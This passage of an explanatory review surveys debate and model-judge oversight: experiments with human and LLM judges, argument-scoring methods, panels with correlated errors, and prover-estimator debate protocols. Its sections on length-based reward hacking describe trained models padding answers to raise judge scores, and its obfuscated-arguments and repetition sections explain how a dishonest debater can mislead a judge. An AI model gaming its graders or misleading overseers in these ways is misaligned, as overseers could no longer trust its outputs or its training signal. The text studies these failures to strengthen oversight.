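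Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference between the formats was largest for people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in debates and fell from 63.4% to about 56% in consultancies. Sceptics improved in both formats.

When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one gave it up 51% of the time. When a consultant argued for the right answer, judges who had started with the wrong one accepted the correction 75% of the time. The table shows how often judges moved in each direction in consultancies and in debates, grouped by their initial confidence.

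| Confidence at the start | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 40.7% → 11.8% | 53.6% → 61.5% |
| 40–70% | 35.6% → 20.2% | 46.5% → 50.0% |
| Above 70% | 26.7% → 13.1% | 41.9% → 33.3% |

The reductions in the middle column are statistically significant, but none of the differences in the last column are. So debate helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning right answers. Two opposing cases of similar strength should roughly cancel out on the log-odds scale and leave a judge near their initial view, which would protect right answers. But cancelling alone would protect wrong answers too. People still corrected many of those, so they must have learned something from the debates.

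Rahman and colleagues then used models as judges. In debates about the Covid claims, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, about the same as people. Qwen2.5-7B was 19 points less accurate in consultancies, barely above the 50% it would get by always believing the consultant. When GPT-4o played a judge with the age, politics and Covid beliefs of one of the participants, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew these details. It isn't clear why playing a particular person should help. GPT-4o's training data also probably covered many of these claims, so some of its accuracy may not come from the debates. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change.

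### When the wrong side wins

A judge can weigh the arguments properly and still pick the wrong answer, because the honest side may have argued badly or nobody may have quoted the key passage. Khan and colleagues read every transcript from their final experiment in which a human judge chose wrongly, which was 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had not properly answered its opponent. Some of these judges may have chosen correctly given the evidence they saw. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the key evidence.

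Other failures are clearly the judge's fault. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were on logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge failed to use it. The tests of single models showed the same gap between recognising evidence and acting on it, except that here the debater had already recognised the evidence for the judge. The other twelve debates used questions from a test of common misconceptions. Half of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited it.

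Judges may also favour the side they already expect to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in people who knew that a model was right most of the time. In the first of two studies, 192 participants each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question a model whose own first answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

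Seeing both sides gave no significant overall benefit. Participants who saw both sides were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. But they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, and they deferred to it less. Their log-odds moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 on average, against 1.60 for the others. A source that is right 75% of the time should move log-odds by ln 3, or about 1.10, so on average the participants who saw both sides gave the model almost exactly the weight its accuracy justified. But their final probabilities were further from the truth than the other group's, so many individuals must have moved too far or in the wrong direction.

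In the second study, 106 people checked GPT-4's answers online, spending about twenty minutes on each question. They tended to become more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Giving them a list of points to investigate, also written by GPT-4, did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the list and 74% without it. All of these judges were people, so the study can't show whether model judges share the bias. A model judge that is given the answer a stronger model chose could plausibly make the same mistake.

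### Comparing models with a formal score

Counting correct verdicts doesn't show whether a judge follows how the arguments in a debate bear on one another. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested this with a score from argumentation theory, a field that represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. The score, QuAD, runs from 0 to 1, and in this study every argument starts at 0.5. The formulas are

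score if attacked = start × (1 − attacker's score)

score if supported = 1 − (1 − start) × (1 − supporter's score)

With several attackers or supporters, the formula includes one bracket for each. An argument that has both gets the average of the two results.

Three arguments from one of the study's debates, about random breath tests for drivers, illustrate the method. The main claim is that the tests deter drunk driving. A supporting argument is that they reduce accidents. An objection to that argument is that repeat offenders won't respond to the tests.

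- Nothing attacks or supports the objection, so it keeps its score of 0.5.
- The supporting argument falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.
- The main claim rises to 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.625.

Without the objection, the supporting argument would have kept its 0.5 and the main claim would have reached 0.75. So an objection to a supporting argument also weakens the main claim, as it should.

Sanayei and colleagues gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the arguments as a list without the network and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. They used 19 short debates from an online encyclopaedia of arguments, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*. With a plain instruction, the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the QuAD rankings. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning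 raised the correlation to 0.46 on the short debates and 0.35 on the play. The next table breaks down the results for the short debates by the length of the arguments and their place in the debate.

| Arguments | Plain instruction | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Second quarter by length | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Third quarter by length | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Longest quarter | 0.24 | 0.63 |
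| Earliest quarter | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second quarter by position | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Third quarter by position | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Latest quarter | 0.19 | 0.51 |

With the plain instruction, the models agreed most closely with the score on the shortest arguments. The worked examples removed most of the difference by length but not the difference by position. These figures show where the models agree with the score, not whether they prefer long arguments. The individual values are also noisy, because a quarter of a short debate is only about three arguments.

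Llama 3 70B's results depended on the order of the arguments. When the researchers rearranged them without changing the network, the model's correlation with worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

QuAD is a poor standard for argument strength, though. Because every argument starts at 0.5, a careful study counts the same as a rumour, and a model that correctly ranks the study higher can lose marks for it. The score also rises with volume. One unopposed supporting argument raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.75, and ten raise it to 0.9995, even if all ten are copies of the first.

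## What follows for oversight that relies on model-judged arguments?

A judge that mistakes volume for strength does more harm when its verdicts decide what another model learns or whether people accept that model's work. In training, a model judge can grade answers that no program can check, and the developer then trains the model towards the highest-graded answers. Debate also depends on the judge's verdict. Developers sometimes combine judges into panels, hoping the majority will outvote a mistaken judge.

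### A weak argument stated five times

In the supplement example, a source that is right 65% of the time supported the claim and one that is right 95% of the time opposed it, which gave the claim a probability of 9%. Suppose the two are arguments and the weaker one appears five times in different words. The restatements add no evidence, so all five together are still worth 0.62 in log-odds. A judge that counts each one in full gives them 5 × 0.62 = 3.10, which is more than the stronger argument's 2.94. It therefore puts the claim at 54% and picks the wrong side.

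A judge that gives restatements less weight is safer, but only up to a point. The table shows the probability the judge would assign to the claim, which should be 9% throughout.

| Weight given to each restatement | Stated 5 times | Stated 10 times | Stated 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54% | 96% | over 99% |
| Half | 25% | 61% | 97% |
| One fifth | 14% | 23% | 51% |
| None | 9% | 9% | 9% |

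If a judge gives each repetition any fixed weight above zero, enough repetition will outweigh a better argument. Current models fall at both ends of this table. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave each extra, fully dependent report almost full weight, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave it almost none.

To weigh the arguments correctly, the judge must know how reliable each one is, which ones share an origin, and how closely their errors are linked. Bara proved that a judge can't determine from the text alone whether two reports are independent. Bara also describes what other information a system could give the judge. A list of the original sources behind each report would reveal known overlaps, but not how much a second report from the same source adds. For that, the judge needs a statistical model of how the reports depend on one another. Reports that list separate sources may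 still be dependent, since two datasets may sample the same population. Anyone who gains influence by appearing independent also has a reason to misstate their sources.

### Training a model on a judge's grades

A slight preference for length matters more in training than in a single verdict, because training reinforces whatever raises the grade, thousands of times. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a study by Singhal and colleagues, who found that when models learned from human preferences, most of the improvement in reward came from longer responses.

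*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers grew longer when models were trained on the verdicts of other language models. The average rose from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. Answers lengthened under every judge used on these questions, so the growth did not come from one judge's particular preferences. The researchers could not tell how much of the added text was useful detail and how much was padding. The training also lacked an effective penalty for moving away from the original model, and such a penalty normally restrains these changes.

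*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports a clearer case of padding. When the researchers added a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability, average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens while the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The answers also became very repetitive, with the share of distinct token pairs dropping from 71% to 18%. The added reward measured only the text's predictability, so this case shows what a badly chosen score can do but provides little evidence about judges that read for content.

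### Corrections for length

Deducting points for length, the obvious remedy, can make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using a reward model (a language model trained to give each answer a numerical score). With the largest deduction, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while Llama's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Without the deduction, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so the deduction caused both changes. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to give confident answers high scores.

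Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it elsewhere, because training leads the model to write new kinds of answers. They re-tested one published correction on five reward models. Across a whole test set, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but within individual questions, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter answers. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias. Length-controlled scoring like AlpacaEval's does test a trained model's new answers, but it wouldn't reveal a rise in overconfidence.

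A length adjustment can also reward the wrong answers. Many training methods generate a group of answers to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.70, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58, which average 0.64. If the last one gets a bonus of 0.12 for being short, its score becomes 0.70 and the average rises to 0.67. Training now reinforces the worst answer and discourages the second best, which still scores 0.66.

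*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that one such method reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers when the scores were finely graded, but for only 0.3% when they were pass or fail. The paper's own method first uses quality alone to identify the above-average answers, then gives a bonus only to the shorter ones in that group. The bonus is smaller when the good answers differ clearly in quality. The table shows the results for two models trained with a reward model.

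| Model | Average tokens | Instruction following | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 3,792 | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Trained on quality alone | 4,207 | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| Trained with the bonus | 2,845 | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 6,571 | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 |
| Trained on quality alone | 7,199 | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 |
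| Trained with the bonus | 4,904 | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 |

Training on quality alone lengthened answers by about a tenth. The bonus then cut length by about a third and kept 98% to 102% of the average improvement. Two other corrections kept only 68% to 76% of the improvement at similar lengths. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that one of them saved more than 40% of tokens on reasoning tasks with no loss of performance. A correction that works on reasoning tasks may do worse on tasks where quality is a matter of degree.

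Instruction following got worse in both models, and shortening the answers did not restore it, so length was probably not the cause. A program can check the answers on the instruction-following test, whereas GPT-4.1 judged the other two tests. Part of the improvement on those two may therefore reflect preferences that GPT-4.1 shares with the reward model, although training may also have improved the writing but made it less precise.

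### Panels of judges

A panel of model judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement is because certain wrong options are more plausible than others. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when the models came from different companies.

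Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each such judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. Training a strong model on such grades would push it towards the judge's errors. A judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer might do better, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

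In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of ten model judges. By the formula for correlated estimates, the ten together provide as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge.

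In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because the majority vote diluted its verdicts with weaker and largely redundant ones. The paper also cites an earlier study in which panels of smaller, varied models beat a single large judge. Both results can be true because whether a panel beats a single judge depends on how different the judges are and how good the best one is. A developer who wants to use only the best judge needs examples with known answers to identify it.

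Asking one judge the same question several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit of eight judges from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families, tested majority votes over repeated verdicts from the same judge. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained. They had a smaller verbosity bias, as described earlier, and swapping the positions of the two answers changed 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, compared with 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's.

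This example is awkward because a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with more votes if its errors are independent, falling to about 43% accuracy with five. The correlations between repeated verdicts are more informative. They were between 0.94 and 0.97 for a Qwen3 judge, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for a MiniMax judge. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts would be right 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the audit's formula gives 71%. Juries that mixed different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

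Bara's *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* measures how overconfident a system becomes when it ignores this dependence. The title refers to the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. A small Haiku-class model estimated a company's revenue from invented memos, and a formula combined the estimates into a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the formula treated every estimate as independent, the interval contained it 94.0% of the time after one reading of a memo but only 26.3% after 32 readings of the same memo. A simulation with no language model showed a similar decline, from 94.9% to 38.1%.

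The same formula was nearly right, at 92.7%, with 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, so the number of estimates was not itself the problem. A formula that accounted for which estimates shared a memo stayed between 85% and 94% for up to 32 readings. It fell short of 95% partly because the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its errors. Adjusting for this brought the figure to about 95%, though Bara added the adjustment only after seeing the simpler formula fail.

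Grouping the reports by similar wording could not replace knowing their origins. The average number of groups rose by 1.4 when the explanations changed in style, but changed by only 0.04 when the number of real sources rose from one to four. These experiments used one small model, one kind of document and a formula for all the weighing, so they show how useful information about origins is to a system that uses it correctly.

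### Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Volume can also mislead a judge without any repetition. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano studied debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often give a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, though neither could find it. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but finding them is far beyond present methods. A dishonest debater claims that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but identifying a false one would be a large step towards factoring the number. Dividing the range further only produces more statements of the same kind.

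The additive scale shows why checking a few steps of a long argument hardly helps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is either entirely sound or wrong in exactly one place. If there is an error, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Finding no error adds only ln(1/0.98) = 0.02 to the log-odds that the argument is sound. The judge would have to check most of the steps to tell a flawed argument from a sound one.

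Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough to stay correct unless they contain many errors. They admit that the factoring example is too easy, since an honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They saw no such giveaway in the physics debates. Those debates involved few people and problems, so they show that the difficulty can arise, but not how often it would between trained models.

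### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw in the opponent's argument.

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
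4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns rewards mainly by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only pick a subclaim at random, so it will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. The prover therefore gains little by hiding the flaw from the estimator if it can't find the flaw itself.

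An honest prover needs an argument that doesn't fail when one of its parts is slightly uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error among those 50 overturns the majority, and ρ is 50.

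Under these rules, an honest prover with a stable argument can win if it knows the answer to every subclaim. Against a dishonest prover, an honest estimator can win on average using not much more compute than the prover. The compute needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so that number has to stay small. The protocol rejects a true claim if every available argument for it is unstable. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it excludes most mathematical proofs, because one false step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for those. Their work is so far theoretical, with no language model trials, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem.

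*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. The opponent either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim for further debate. In the example with two-thirds of the studies, if the claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies said to support it don't, so the opponent has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. Over five levels of subclaims, the chance of reaching a false statement is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking everything, with 99 subclaims at each level, would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

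Their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer resources if it treats human judgments as answers to be looked up, with no further assumptions about them.

Neither protocol removes the problem of shared origins. In the drug example, the two sides have agreed that a majority of studies settles the question. If five of the studies report the same trial, they still count as five, and the debate checks only whether each of them supports the drug. Someone has to group the studies by trial before the debate begins.

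After Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the original protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Theory can't settle how many important questions have stable arguments. But these protocols limit how much volume can influence the final judge, who rules on one narrow claim rather than the whole argument.

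### Telling judges where arguments come from

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed near-perfect weighting in the tests by Shao and colleagues, which is a good reason to be optimistic about judges that receive the right information. A judge with that skill would leave the argument stated five times at 0.62.

Ordinary web pages seldom come with such information, but an overseer runs the debaters and judges, and so can record which documents each one read and which reports drew on earlier reports. This record makes it much easier to remove copies before the judge reads them. It won't show what the models absorbed from the same training data, so the overseer has to estimate their shared errors separately. Hossain and colleagues propose doing this with a small set of examples that have trusted answers.

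A single statement from a good critic can also help, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues argue that these errors are the more harmful ones in training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They recommend testing whether the critic and the judge meet their two conditions before relying on debate. Their study measured the accuracy of the verdicts but did not train a model on them.

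Even with complete records of where the arguments came from, the judge still has to decide how strong each separate argument is. Strong models were poorly calibrated at this in the biology test by Igoe and colleagues.
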